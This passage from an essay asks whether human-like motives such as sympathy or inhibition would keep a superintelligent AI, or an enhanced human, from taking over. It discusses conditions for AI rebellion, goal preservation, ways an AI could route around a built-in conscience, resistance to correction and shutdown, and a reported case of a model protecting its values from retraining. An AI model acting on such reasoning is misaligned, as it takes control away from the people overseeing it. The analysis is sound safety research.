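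Programmers would also need to find the right strength of sympathy. Byrnes reasons that if too little has no effect and too much leads to forced bliss, some amount in between should work. But there might be no such amount, because sympathy strong enough to protect people could already be strong enough to make the AI override their wishes.

All of this applies to a machine that nobody has announced, and its motives would form differently from those of present language models. A language model is first trained on human text, and its developers usually stop adjusting its connections before they release it. Byrnes's machine would get its desires from its reward function and keep revising them for as long as it ran. We can therefore infer little about how such a machine would behave from a chatbot's good manners. If language models become superintelligent first, much of Byrnes's plan may be unnecessary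 or impossible to apply.

### Whether a safe AI has to resemble us

Hinton and Byrnes assume that a superintelligence will be safe only if it cares about people in something like the way people do. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar assumption but conclude that training produces a tangle of strange drives, so a superintelligence will want a world that is worthless to humans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that how human-like an AI's motives are matters much less if the AI has a different job. He wrote the essay shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic.

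Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI free to shape the long-term future as it thinks best would need values that are almost exactly right, because a small error becomes enormous when a very powerful mind pursues it to the limit. Human-like motives with even minor flaws would not be enough. Even an AI with perfect values would probably take over the world, since that would be the surest way to bring about a good future. Carlsmith also points out that the usual arguments for why small errors matter so much apply to small differences between people. If those arguments are correct, a superintelligent human with ordinary human values would also be a poor choice of ruler.

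He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse to "go rogue", for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power. Safety then depends on how the AI judges its own possible actions, and he thinks these judgements can be somewhat strange without being dangerous. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs from it in some odd cases. The second AI is still safe if schmonesty matches honesty in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. People manage in much the same way, since no two people have exactly the same idea of honesty.

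Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats. A program may classify photographs by strange features and still be right about nearly every new one. If it had to produce the most catlike image possible, relying on those features could give a bizarre result. Refusing forbidden actions is more like classifying photographs, while optimising the future is more like producing the most catlike image.

He names four things that determine whether an AI will rebel: how much it wants power, how content it is without rebelling, how strongly it objects to the methods it would have to use, and how much it fears failure. Put roughly as a formula, it rebels if

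pA > S + I + (1 − p)F

where p is the chance of success, A is the value of power to the AI, S is its satisfaction with the alternative, I is its inhibition, and F is the cost of failing. Take invented values of 100 for A, 20 for S, 30 for I and 100 for F. With an even chance of success, the left side is 50 and the right side is 100, so the AI behaves. With a 99% chance, the left side is 99 and the right side is only 51. Fear of failure protects people from a weak AI but hardly at all from a very strong one, which has to be content or inhibited. Carlsmith puts much of his hope in inhibition, and nothing in the formula requires it to come from love.

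Yudkowsky and Soares expect at least one of an AI's many drives to be impossible to satisfy, so that it could always use a little more matter and energy. This is plausible, since an AI with a hundred independent drives, each with a 3% chance of being insatiable, would have about a 95% chance of having at least one that is. Carlsmith replies that an AI that wants more might still not rebel, because its objections to rebelling might outweigh that desire. He is thinking mainly of AIs somewhat more capable than today's, which could not take over easily and could help researchers make later AIs safe.

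The two sides disagree most about how far good behaviour will carry over to new situations. Carlsmith is encouraged that present AIs usually follow instructions even in situations their training didn't cover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that present AIs only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, while a superintelligence would meet them constantly because it would have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might be able to avoid so large a change by making an AI more capable only where it has no chance to do harm, then training and testing it thoroughly at its new level, and continuing to check a random sample of its work. This is possible, but it requires competing companies to be patient.

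Carlsmith admits that inhibitions can fail. An AI that refuses to lie may find a way to take power without lying. If its objection to lying is too weak, a large enough prize will overcome it. If the objection is absolute, the AI may become so anxious about saying anything false that it is no longer useful. He finds a superintelligence with alien motives extremely frightening and wants researchers to find a way to avoid building one.

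A commenter on the essay who sides with Yudkowsky and Soares raises an objection related to Byrnes's ideas. People sometimes keep rules about their own conduct, the commenter argues, because they care what sort of person they are, and that concern grows out of the wish for approval. Developers mostly train AIs to get results, so a rule against lying would be a superficial addition to a mind directed mainly at achieving its goals, and a clever enough mind would find ways around it. If the commenter is right, Carlsmith's AI could have strange concepts but would still need something like human pride to keep its own rules.

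## Whether human motives would hold in a person with overwhelming power

Copying human pride or sympathy into a machine is worthwhile only if these motives reliably keep humans from terrible acts. The case for the superintelligent child likewise assumes that protective motives rule out exterminating humanity. No single person has ever had the power to do that, so nobody can test the assumption directly. The evidence comes from people with ordinary abilities, and much of it concerns how they treated people outside their own group.

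### The dispute over "99%"

When Benson-Tilsen defended enhanced children on LessWrong, he made a rough guess that 99% of people are kind or neutral. By "neutral" he meant people who may not be generous but don't actively harm others, even when they have the choice. One critic replied that the wars and genocides of the twentieth century easily disproved the figure. The critic expected at least 20% of Americans to support harming the critic or the critic's friends, for example by voting for politicians who would hurt groups they hated.

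In the exchange, 99% also referred to how much of the work of making a good mind is already done when the starting point is a human. On this view, slight selection of genes for kindness and wisdom, plus a kind upbringing, would be enough in most cases. The critic lowered this figure to 90% at most, because of the number of psychopaths and narcissists. This use of 99% is easy to confuse with the other one, but a person can be decent in ordinary life and still lack whatever it takes to be safe with unlimited power, and the last 1% of the work could be the hardest.

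Another critic brought up the species that humans have driven to extinction. Benson-Tilsen answered that he was talking about individual humans, and no single person wiped out the dodo. But a superintelligent person could do alone what used to take a whole society. Most of these extinctions also didn't require hatred. People wanted land or food and, much like the coffee robot, didn't care enough about what was in the way.

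The most difficult objection for Benson-Tilsen concerned accountability. Nobody on LessWrong would trust an AI just because it behaved well while its makers could still switch it off. The critic argued that the same caution should apply to people, who may be nice because they are weak and have to be. Most of the kind people we know have never had great power with little accountability. Benson-Tilsen replied that the harm done by bad individuals is tiny compared with extinction, and that raising someone's IQ from 160 to 195 would not enable them to kill everyone. This defends his own proposal well, but it doesn't cover the superintelligent baby, which would be able to kill everyone.

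Caplan made a similar argument when he remarked that humanity isn't "automatically nice" either. He thought the warning about AI needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a "non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found this plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and he was no more afraid of them than of the un-nice governments that already exist. A superintelligent person should also be judged by whether they have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. One of Caplan's readers objected that humans tend to be nice within their own groups because they depend on one another and compete with other groups. A superintelligent person would depend less on the group.

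### Whether infants prefer kindness

Protective motives would probably be more dependable if people were born with them. In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Offered both characters, all twelve six-month-olds and fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

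Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animated videos and had detailed advice from Hamlin, but 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper, as chance would predict. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, then organised an attempt in 37 laboratories. They analysed data from 567 infants, who saw either the original scene or a version in which the characters pushed a lifeless object. Of those who saw the original scene, 49% chose the helper.

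These failures concern one puppet show, and the wider evidence is better. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis, pools 181 results from earlier studies of 4,036 infants and estimates the preference for kind characters at 64%, where chance would give 50%. Larger studies found smaller effects, so the true figure may be lower. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested 141 infants online. The infants looked more at a puppet that always returned a lost ball than at one that always took it away, but their preference became unreliable when one of five acts was out of character.

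*Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, 2025) reports three experiments in which five-day-old babies watched a friendly event on one side of a screen and an unfriendly one on the other. They looked longer at the friendly event, but only when the figures interacted with each other. The experiments included 90 newborns, according to *Kindness counts*, a University of British Columbia announcement. Babies that young have had little time to learn, so this is some evidence of an inborn preference.

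Liking helpers is not the same as being kind, though. An infant is helpless and benefits from staying close to anyone who helps, and a tyrant also prefers helpful servants. In a later experiment (2013), Hamlin and colleagues found that infants preferred a puppet that mistreated another puppet whose taste in food differed from the infants' own. So even if the preference for helpers is inborn, it may have exceptions for those who are different, and a superintelligent person would be very different from everyone else.

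### Intelligence, psychopathy and kindness

One person in the LessWrong exchange pointed out that Hitler was not a genius and argued that history's cleverest people had mostly done good. On this view, superintelligent children would be easier to make kind, because they would see more clearly that cruelty is irrational. If so, people with the most dangerous personalities should tend to be less intelligent.

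Psychologists have studied this mostly through psychopathy, a cluster of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, manipulativeness and impulsivity. Their standard measure is a 20-item checklist scored from 0 to 40, and people who score at least 30 usually count as psychopaths. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults. They estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths by the various definitions in those studies, but only 1.2% by the checklist. Even the lower figure would mean about 70 million people worldwide, though it is uncertain because the studies that used the checklist were small and some had unusual samples, such as 203 American managers and executives.

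Intelligence makes very little difference. Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, pooled results from 27,094 people and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. To see how weak this is, consider someone whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the average, as in Benson-Tilsen's proposal. If the same straight-line relationship held that far out, which nobody knows, the person's expected psychopathy score would be

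−0.07 × 7 = −0.49

or about half a standard deviation below average. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would reduce the share of psychopaths from 1.2% to about 0.3%. This would be useful, but it is hardly a guarantee. It also assumes that raising someone's intelligence would make them less psychopathic, and a correlation can't show that.

Even this small benefit may not involve kindness. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, reports no meaningful relationship between intelligence and psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism (a cold, manipulative attitude to other people). The exception was a small negative correlation with the reckless and criminal side of psychopathy, so more intelligent people seem to be slightly less reckless but no less callous. The paper also cites earlier research in which cognitive ability was unrelated to scores for honesty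 and humility on personality tests.

There is better evidence that intelligent people behave well. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that more intelligent people were less likely to become offenders. In a 2019 study by the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos, groups with higher intelligence cooperated more in a game they played repeatedly. The difference was large when a quick gain would lead to a greater loss later. But these results may show only that intelligent people are better at seeing when bad behaviour would harm their own interests. A superintelligent person whom nobody could punish might see just as clearly that bad behaviour would benefit them.

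Research on psychopathy also bears on whether empathy prevents cruelty. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. Groups with higher psychopathy scores shared other people's feelings less, by about 0.4 standard deviations on average. If both groups follow a bell curve, roughly a third of the more psychopathic people still shared others' feelings more than the average person in the comparison group did.

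Other researchers doubt that there is any difference. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* describes how the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues reviewed 66 studies, which used the standard checklist and included 5,711 people. Of the 1,672 effects, 89% were not statistically significant. Many non-significant effects can still add up to a real difference, but the reviewers found the reporting too poor for a proper meta-analysis. Larsen has also cited a meta-analysis of 23 studies that found no robust difference in moral judgement between psychopaths and other people.

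Whether or not psychopaths lack empathy, they are a problem for the argument that human moral instincts would make a superintelligence safe. If they lack it, at least one human in a hundred is missing an important protective motive. If their empathy is normal, people can feel for others and know right from wrong, yet still treat others callously.

### Ordinary people who took part in genocide

Psychopaths are too rare to have carried out the genocides of the twentieth century by themselves. The historian Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit that shot or deported tens of thousands of Jews in occupied Poland. Most of its men were middle-aged, working-class and from Hamburg. Browning (2024) explains in *Ordinary Men* that nobody had picked them for the task. They were the men left after other units had taken the younger ones. Few had ever fired a weapon in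 combat, so earlier fighting hadn't brutalised them.

Before the battalion's first massacre, at Józefów in July 1942, its commander offered to excuse the older men who didn't feel up to it, and about a dozen accepted. Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of the men never became killers. The rest could not truthfully say that refusal would have meant death. In hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant or lawyer documented a single case of someone being put to death for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Some policemen shot when others were present but held back when nobody was checking.

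This last detail makes the evidence harder to apply to a superintelligence. Many of these men killed partly to fit in, to protect their careers or to obey. A person with overwhelming power would escape some of these pressures, because they would have no commander and no need to impress comrades. But they might also be able to commit genocide without help, while a genocide by ordinary means needs thousands of willing people, who could refuse.

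Sympathy also seems to work best at close range. The policemen at Józefów shot their victims at point-blank range, and many found it horrifying. Deporting people to the death camp at Treblinka was easier for them, because others did the killing out of sight. Browning contrasts them with officials who scheduled trains or compiled lists and never saw the people they helped to kill. A superintelligent person would probably also act from far away, through machines.

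The numbers from Rwanda are somewhat more encouraging. In 1994, members of the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people in three months, most of them from the Tutsi minority. In LSE's *Social networks and close quarters*, the political scientist Omar McDoom estimates that three in four Hutu men did not organise or commit any act of violence. In *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2023) used local court convictions to count between 847,000 and 888,000 participants. Most were guilty only of property crimes. About 230,000 were guilty of violence, and 11% of these violent offenders committed a quarter of the violent crimes.

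McDoom interviewed several hundred Rwandans and mapped where the genocide's killers, bystanders and victims had lived in one community. Killers had much larger social networks than people who didn't take part. People who lived within 300 metres of a killer were more likely to join in, and someone who lived alone at the top of a hill was far less likely to. Ordinary murderers in Rwanda are mostly men in their twenties, but the people accused of genocide had an average age of nearly 35. Nyseth Nzitatira suggested, according to Science News, that these men saw killing as an adult's duty to defend the community.

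So some of the listed protective motives, such as attachment and the desire for approval, helped draw people into the killing. A defender of the argument could answer that these men meant to protect their own people and did not want to end humanity. That is true, but it is unclear whom a superintelligent person would regard as their own people.

### Whether ordinary people would still belong

The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) argue that kindness to one's own group and hostility to others evolved together. In their computer model, each person is either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them. Altruism puts the individual at a disadvantage, and hostility means losing the benefits of peaceful exchange with other groups, so neither trait would normally spread by itself. But people with both traits will risk their lives fighting for their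 group. Groups with many such fighters win more wars, and their descendants replace the losers. The simulated populations tended to become either selfish and mostly peaceful, or altruistic and warlike.

A model like this can show only that such a history is possible, and researchers still disagree about how common war was among early humans. If Choi and Bowles are right, though, human altruism may come with hostility toward outsiders. A person who inherited both would be safe to others as long as they saw everyone as part of their group.

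There are reasons to think that a superintelligent person would still see ordinary people as part of their own group. They would have ordinary parents, would have learned a human language and would probably have loved people much less clever than themselves. A single superintelligent person would also have no equals to form a rival group with, so their only company would be ordinary people. Several people enhanced together would have one another, and could come to see everybody else as outsiders.

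In a related argument about AI, one of Caplan's readers quoted the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects very intelligent AIs to be interested mainly in other AIs, as goats are in other goats. Schmidhuber meant this to be reassuring, because people are much cleverer than ants and haven't exterminated them. Another reader replied that people leave ants alone because ants are useful. A third thought dogs, cats and horses were a better comparison, since laws protect them.

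The comparison with pets suits a superintelligent human better than it suits an AI, because the affection people feel for dogs is a human motive. People also spend a lot of money saving animals that are of no practical use to them, but an animal's chances depend heavily on whether people find it appealing. A superintelligent person with a normal human affection for weaker creatures might keep humanity alive and well but, like Hinton's AI mother, leave it no say in the important decisions.

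### What power does to people

Even someone who begins by caring about everyone might change after gaining power. The best-known experiment on this is Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison study of 1971, which Browning compares with the police battalion. Zimbardo excluded volunteers with abnormal scores on psychological tests and randomly assigned the rest to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. Within six days, about a third of the eleven guards had become cruel and were inventing new ways to harass the prisoners, while only two treated them kindly. But Thibault Le Texier (2019) found from the study's archives that the experimenters had coached the guards to be tough. The study is therefore poor evidence that power alone makes people cruel.

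A more careful experiment by the economist Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) used real money. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would receive, and could earn more by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers or more options to choose from. A second study followed leaders over time. The more honest ones behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power.

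Other results suggest that power strengthens the motives a person already has. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour among people who cared little about being moral, and with less selfish behaviour among people who cared about it a lot. If so, that would be a reason to choose kind people for enhancement. But these participants had only slight power for a short time and could still expect other people to judge them afterwards, and no ethical experiment could give someone absolute power for decades.

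Parents are a more hopeful example. They have nearly complete power over a newborn, often with nobody watching, and the great majority use it to look after the child. So power over the helpless doesn't always corrupt, at least when strong attachment is present. But evolution prepared people for this kind of power, and hardly anyone feels the same devotion to eight billion strangers.

Countries have occasionally had great power over their rivals without fully using it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union. But it had already destroyed two Japanese cities with them. Its stockpile was also small, and its leaders had to answer to voters, generals and allies, whereas a superintelligent person might not have to answer to anyone.

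People who seek power may also differ from the average person before they gain it. Sanz-García and colleagues found more psychopathy in samples from businesses and other organisations than among students or the general public. They also describe an online survey of 5,400 people in Britain in which company chief executives had the highest levels of psychopathic traits, and care workers and nurses were among those with the lowest. This kind of selection would matter a great deal for adults competing to be the first to receive a brain implant, but it would not affect the superintelligent child, because a baby doesn't seek power.

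### People who would accept the end of humanity

The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States and found broad agreement that humanity should not go extinct. Participants also compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most saw a bigger difference between the first two than between the last two. They were thinking mainly about the people who would die, and much less about the generations that would never exist. More of them considered extinction uniquely bad when the researchers drew their attention to the long-term future, or described a catastrophe that did less direct harm.

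The survey only partly supports the idea that human motives make extermination unthinkable. People are horrified by mass killing, but most don't treat the complete end of humanity as a separate, absolute limit. Someone who had overcome their horror enough to kill most of humanity might feel little extra resistance to killing the rest. The survey also measured stated opinions, which can differ from what people would do with real power.

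A few people want humanity to end. The philosopher Émile Torres has written about people and groups who might destroy the world if they had the means, including apocalyptic sects and radical environmentalists. Some believe they would be doing good, for example because a world without life would contain no suffering. Such people may have strong protective motives that lead them to a terrible conclusion. Technically skilled people can join such groups too. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had recruited trained scientists.

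David Althaus and Tobias Baumann (2020), who study risks of extreme future suffering, are more worried about cruel people who want power, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They fear that new technology could let such a person do far more damage, and they want developers of genetic enhancement to make sure it doesn't produce malevolent people. A commenter in the LessWrong exchange went much further, claiming that almost everyone has some sadism. The commenter thought a cruel superhuman would be worse than an AI that killed people for their atoms, because a sadist wants living victims. Someone replied that people don't seem to become more sadistic as they become more intelligent, which fits the research on psychopathy. Even so, human motives would have to prevent other disasters besides extermination.

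### How many people have the means

How dangerous these rare people are depends on how many people could act on such a wish. Suppose that N people each have the means to exterminate humanity, and each has a probability p of using them. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does so is

(1 − p)^N

Let p be one in a million. With one such person, the chance that nobody uses the means is 99.9999%. With a million such people, it is

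(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

so the chance of survival is only about 37%. It falls to 50% at roughly 693,000 people. If p is instead the chance that a person uses the means in any given year, the same sum applies to a thousand people who keep this power for a thousand years.

One in a million is a very optimistic figure for p. Suppose Benson-Tilsen is right that 99% of people are harmless even when they have the choice, and that one in ten of the others would eventually use this power. Then p is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If ten people had the power, there would still be a 99% chance that none of them used it, but with a thousand people the chance would again be about 37%. Benson-Tilsen's estimate could therefore be correct and still provide little comfort, because a society can easily live with 1% of its members being dangerous only if each of them can harm just a few others.

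The formula leaves out that enhanced people might stop one another, as Benson-Tilsen hopes a moral majority would. Adding more people could make everyone safer if defence is easier than attack, but each additional person adds to the danger if a single attacker can succeed before anyone reacts, as with a sufficiently deadly engineered virus. The decisions may not be independent either, because enhanced people who share an upbringing or beliefs could all make the same choice.

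With a single superintelligent baby, N is 1 and the risk depends entirely on p. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extermination would be a terrible risk to take with eight billion lives, though much smaller than the risk pessimists expect from a superintelligent AI. But these values of p are guesses based on people who never had such power. If power corrupts most people, or if a superintelligent mind stops seeing other people as its own kind, the baby could be far more dangerous than its parents' good character would suggest.

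## Whether an agent that can rewrite its motives would do so

A motive that survives great power still offers no protection if the agent removes it. Pessimists often raise this point against proposals to build human-like care into an AI. Suppose engineers give a superintelligent AI something like sympathy for people. That sympathy consists of numbers in a file, and an AI that controls its own servers can edit the file. Sekatskaya asks why an AI whose moral sense prevents a takeover wouldn't delete that moral sense and then take over. Hinton has the same worry, and doubts whether care would last in an AI that can change its own code.

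The question rests on the assumption that the AI wants to take over and that its moral sense is holding it back. An AI that really cared about people might not want to take over, and it would need a reason to want to stop caring. The standard reply to the objection that it would rewrite its motives is that it would normally have a good reason to keep caring.

### Why Gandhi refuses the pill

Goal preservation is an agent's tendency to protect its present goals from change, because an agent with different goals would serve the present ones badly. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would have this tendency. The usual illustration on LessWrong is Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows that he would kill them if he took it. He makes the choice by his present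 goals, even though he might be delighted with the change afterward.

Suppose the pill comes with a gain that Gandhi rates at 10, such as a donation to a hospital, and that his later self would cause deaths that he now rates at a loss of 100. Taking the pill is then worth

10 − 100 = −90

The later self might rate the same deaths at plus 50, but that doesn't affect the decision. If Gandhi thinks the pill has a probability q of turning him into a killer, taking it is worth 10 − 100q, which is positive whenever q is below 10%. So an agent that preserves its goals may still risk changing them if the risk looks small enough.

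In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it had wanted before. Omohundro therefore expected AI systems to study themselves closely before any upgrade, since even a subtle change in their goals would affect everything they did afterwards. Bostrom later listed goal preservation, along with survival and resources, among the things that agents with almost any goal would seek. Pessimists expect an AI to resist being switched off because of this theory, which also predicts that a kind AI would try to stay kind.

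The argument that an agent would preserve its goals also applies to an AI whose motives are slightly wrong, which is why most AI safety researchers consider goal preservation a danger. In 2024 a language model acted to protect its values from retraining. But when Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues tested 25 models the following year, that model was the only one that consistently seemed to be protecting its goals.

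Omohundro allowed for three exceptions. An AI might have a contrived goal that refers to the goals stored inside it, or it might delete part of a very long list of goals to save memory. In the third, more realistic case, an AI in a conflict could give itself a real desire for revenge at any cost and let its rivals see it, to deter them from attacking. Such a desire would be unwelcome in a kind AI, but the same reasoning could also help people. An AI that was still weak and needed their trust might make itself care about them and let them inspect the change.

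Bostrom pointed out that people sometimes choose new motives too. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love it for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now. They accept this change because they want a family, so they are still judging it by their current motives.

### Three ways to value a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when goal preservation holds. Their imaginary agent acts in a series of steps, and at each step it can also replace its goals or its way of choosing actions. Its goals give every step a score between 0 and 1. Later scores count for less: a score k steps ahead counts for γ^k of its face value, where γ is a number below 1. The highest total it can expect is

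1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is 100 if γ is 0.99.

One of their examples is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers a bug that lets it type a certain command instead of a move and change its goal to one that gives every situation a score of 1. Suppose it now averages 0.5 per step, and that after the change it would stop trying to play well and would score 0 by its old goal. Whether it types the command depends on which goal it uses to score the future, and on whether it accounts for the change when predicting its own behaviour.

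| Kind of agent | Goals used to score the future | Predicted behaviour after the change | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have then | Makes no difference | 50 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Present ones | Same as before | 50 | 50 |
| Realistic | Present ones | Stops playing well | 50 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. Afterwards it might care only about surviving, so that nobody could change its goal back, and it could be very hard to stop. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options and might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone, as Gandhi does. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent chooses perfectly to begin with, every later version of itself will also choose perfectly by the original goals. It might still rewrite its code to run faster. Its designers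 would not have to forbid or penalize self-modification.

They admit that realistic agents perform well nearly by definition. The proof is more useful for identifying two conditions: the AI must foresee what a change would do to it, and it must judge the result by its present goals. They warn that an AI built to maximise its reward at each moment may fail the second condition.

Much would depend on whether a caring AI wanted people to be well or wanted the pleasant feeling of having helped them. In the second case, it could give itself the feeling without helping anyone. Omohundro makes a similar point about a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is a high number on the counter, it can raise the number directly, but if its goal is to win games, the counter is useful only as a record. The proof covers only changes to the agent itself, so even a realistic agent might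 tamper with the information it receives.

Realistic agents also resist correction. If designers gave one an imperfect goal and planned to improve it later, the agent would try to stop them. If the designers meant it to learn better values from experience, it might switch off the learning. Parents rely on children being unable to do this. A three-year-old with the same power could make its current character permanent, and the result would be bad even if the child was unusually sweet.

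### Motives that feel like obstacles

People would rather lose some of their motives. Someone with a fear of flying would happily take a pill that removed it, because they don't value the fear and it stops them from visiting their family. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between having a desire and wanting to have it. An addict may crave a drug and wish the craving would go away. An AI's sympathy for people could be like Gandhi's pacifism, which he valued and would want to keep, or like the fear of flying. The AI's tendency to preserve its goals would protect its sympathy only in the first case.

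Omohundro considers an AI that engineers have designed to feel revulsion at the thought of changing its own code. He expects the AI to treat the revulsion as a problem to solve. It could build a second machine to run the altered program, or add a new layer of software and make its changes there. An AI would probably also find a way around a conscience that engineers had added to it, if its other aims were quite different.

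Guilt and sympathy hurt, so an agent that can rewrite its motives has an obvious reason to remove them. One teetotaller in the police battalion that Browning studied recalled that most of his comrades drank so much because the shootings made life unbearable sober. These men were already taking part in the killing and drank to dull their own objections to it. Many would probably have taken a safe pill against horror, so people don't always protect their consciences. But parents' constant worry about their children also hurts, and very few parents would take a pill to stop loving them. People seem to keep a painful feeling when they also value what it is about.

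Conflicting motives cause a different problem. The calculation for Gandhi assumes that he weighs everything he cares about at the same time. If he does, deleting his pacifism gains him little, because he still minds the future deaths when he makes the decision. If the reward were worth 1,000 to him instead of 10, he would accept the deaths without needing to delete anything.

But people often act on whichever motive is strongest at the moment. If Darwin's swallow could have edited her motives when her urge to migrate was strongest, she might have deleted her maternal instinct and spared herself the remorse. People with the same ability would be most tempted to use it when they were angry, ambitious or in love, which is also when they most need a conscience. Some laws make people wait before they buy a gun or complete a divorce. A compulsory delay before any change of motive would help in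 the same way, but a superintelligence would have to impose it on itself.

### One per cent at a time

The blogger Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, made the offer to Gandhi harder to refuse. Gandhi would turn down a million dollars to become a murderer, but now someone offers him the same sum for a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be a very peaceful man and could save lives by giving the money to charity, and then he gets the same offer again.

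The original Gandhi might decide that five pills are the most he can safely take. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has only 95% of the original's reluctance to murder, and he might be content to go down to 90%. If each version of Gandhi is willing to go five points lower, twenty such decisions will bring his reluctance to zero and make him a murderer with a hundred million dollars, even though no version agreed to more than a small change.

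Alexander illustrates the same pattern with the everyday example of playing a computer game late at night. At midnight, another ten minutes seem harmless. They seem just as harmless at ten past, and he ends up playing until sunrise.

A perfectly realistic agent would avoid this trap because it would predict that taking the first pill would lead its later selves to take all the others. It would refuse the first pill unless it could make sure of stopping. Alexander suggests that Gandhi could do this by leaving whatever he treasures most with a friend, who would have orders to destroy it all if he took a sixth pill. The limit of five is arbitrary, but the threat of that loss would give him a reason to keep to it.

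This works because the friend can carry out the threat. A superintelligence could probably outwit or overpower anyone it had appointed to guard its limits, so it would need a safeguard that it could not undo even after becoming cleverer. The slope may also be harder to see in practice than in the story, where each pill's effect is known in advance. An AI might make thousands of small changes to become faster or more accurate, any of which could slightly weaken its concern for people.

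### How mistakes can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to the proof by Everitt and colleagues if the agent is not perfect. They considered an agent whose choices are always nearly the best available, and fall short by at most a small amount ε (epsilon) in total expected value. Without self-modification, it never does worse than that. With self-modification, the loss it may face at step t can be as large as

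ε/γ^(t−1)

until it has lost everything there is to lose.

The reason is that the agent discounts the future. Suppose a change to its program would do no harm for a long time, then cause a disastrous loss of size L at step t. Today that loss counts for only γ^(t−1) × L. If that is less than ε, an agent with imprecision ε might accept the change, even though it would suffer the full loss at step t.

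If γ is 0.9, the agent can expect to gain at most 10. An error ε of 0.01 is a thousandth of that. The possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps and reaches the full 10 after 66 steps. A more patient agent, with γ at 0.99 and an error that is again a thousandth of the maximum, would still reach that point, but only after 688 steps.

Tětek and colleagues also examined agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or too little patience. These agents lose value too, but being able to modify themselves does not increase their worst-case loss, because they never make a change they judge harmful. In this model, a self-modifying agent is therefore less dangerous when it is slightly misinformed than when it is slightly careless in its choices.

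These are worst cases that rest on some pessimistic assumptions. The agent can change anything about itself at any time, nobody can correct it, and it doesn't know that it is prone to error. An AI that did know might be more reluctant to change its motives, though Tětek and colleagues point out that its reasoning about its own mistakes could also be mistaken. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer errors per change than a person would, but it could make changes much more often, and in this model even an extremely small error grows.

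### Rivals without scruples

An agent that always refuses to rewrite its motives can still lose to others that have rewritten theirs. Omohundro describes how competition punishes inconsistent agents. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles, and rivals can profit by selling the tickets. Scruples also put an agent at a disadvantage when others don't share them, even though they aren't inconsistent in this way.

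In a hypothetical market, AI agents with scruples grow by 10% each round and agents without them grow by 20%. If only 1% of the agents lack scruples at the start, they become the majority after 53 rounds and make up about 98% after 100. Every scrupulous agent keeps its motives throughout, but this perfect goal preservation does little for anyone who depends on those agents. Unscrupulous AIs also take over in Hendrycks's example of companies whose AIs may break the law as long as they aren't caught, again without any AI rewriting itself.

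Competition also gives a kind agent a reason to change. Such an agent might conclude that people will suffer if a ruthless rival wins, and that it can win only by learning to lie. Out of concern for people, it would then delete its own honesty. Goal preservation would then work against one of the motives that made the agent safe. A single superintelligence, or a single superintelligent baby, would face less of this pressure if it had no serious rivals.

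### The Psychopathy Pill

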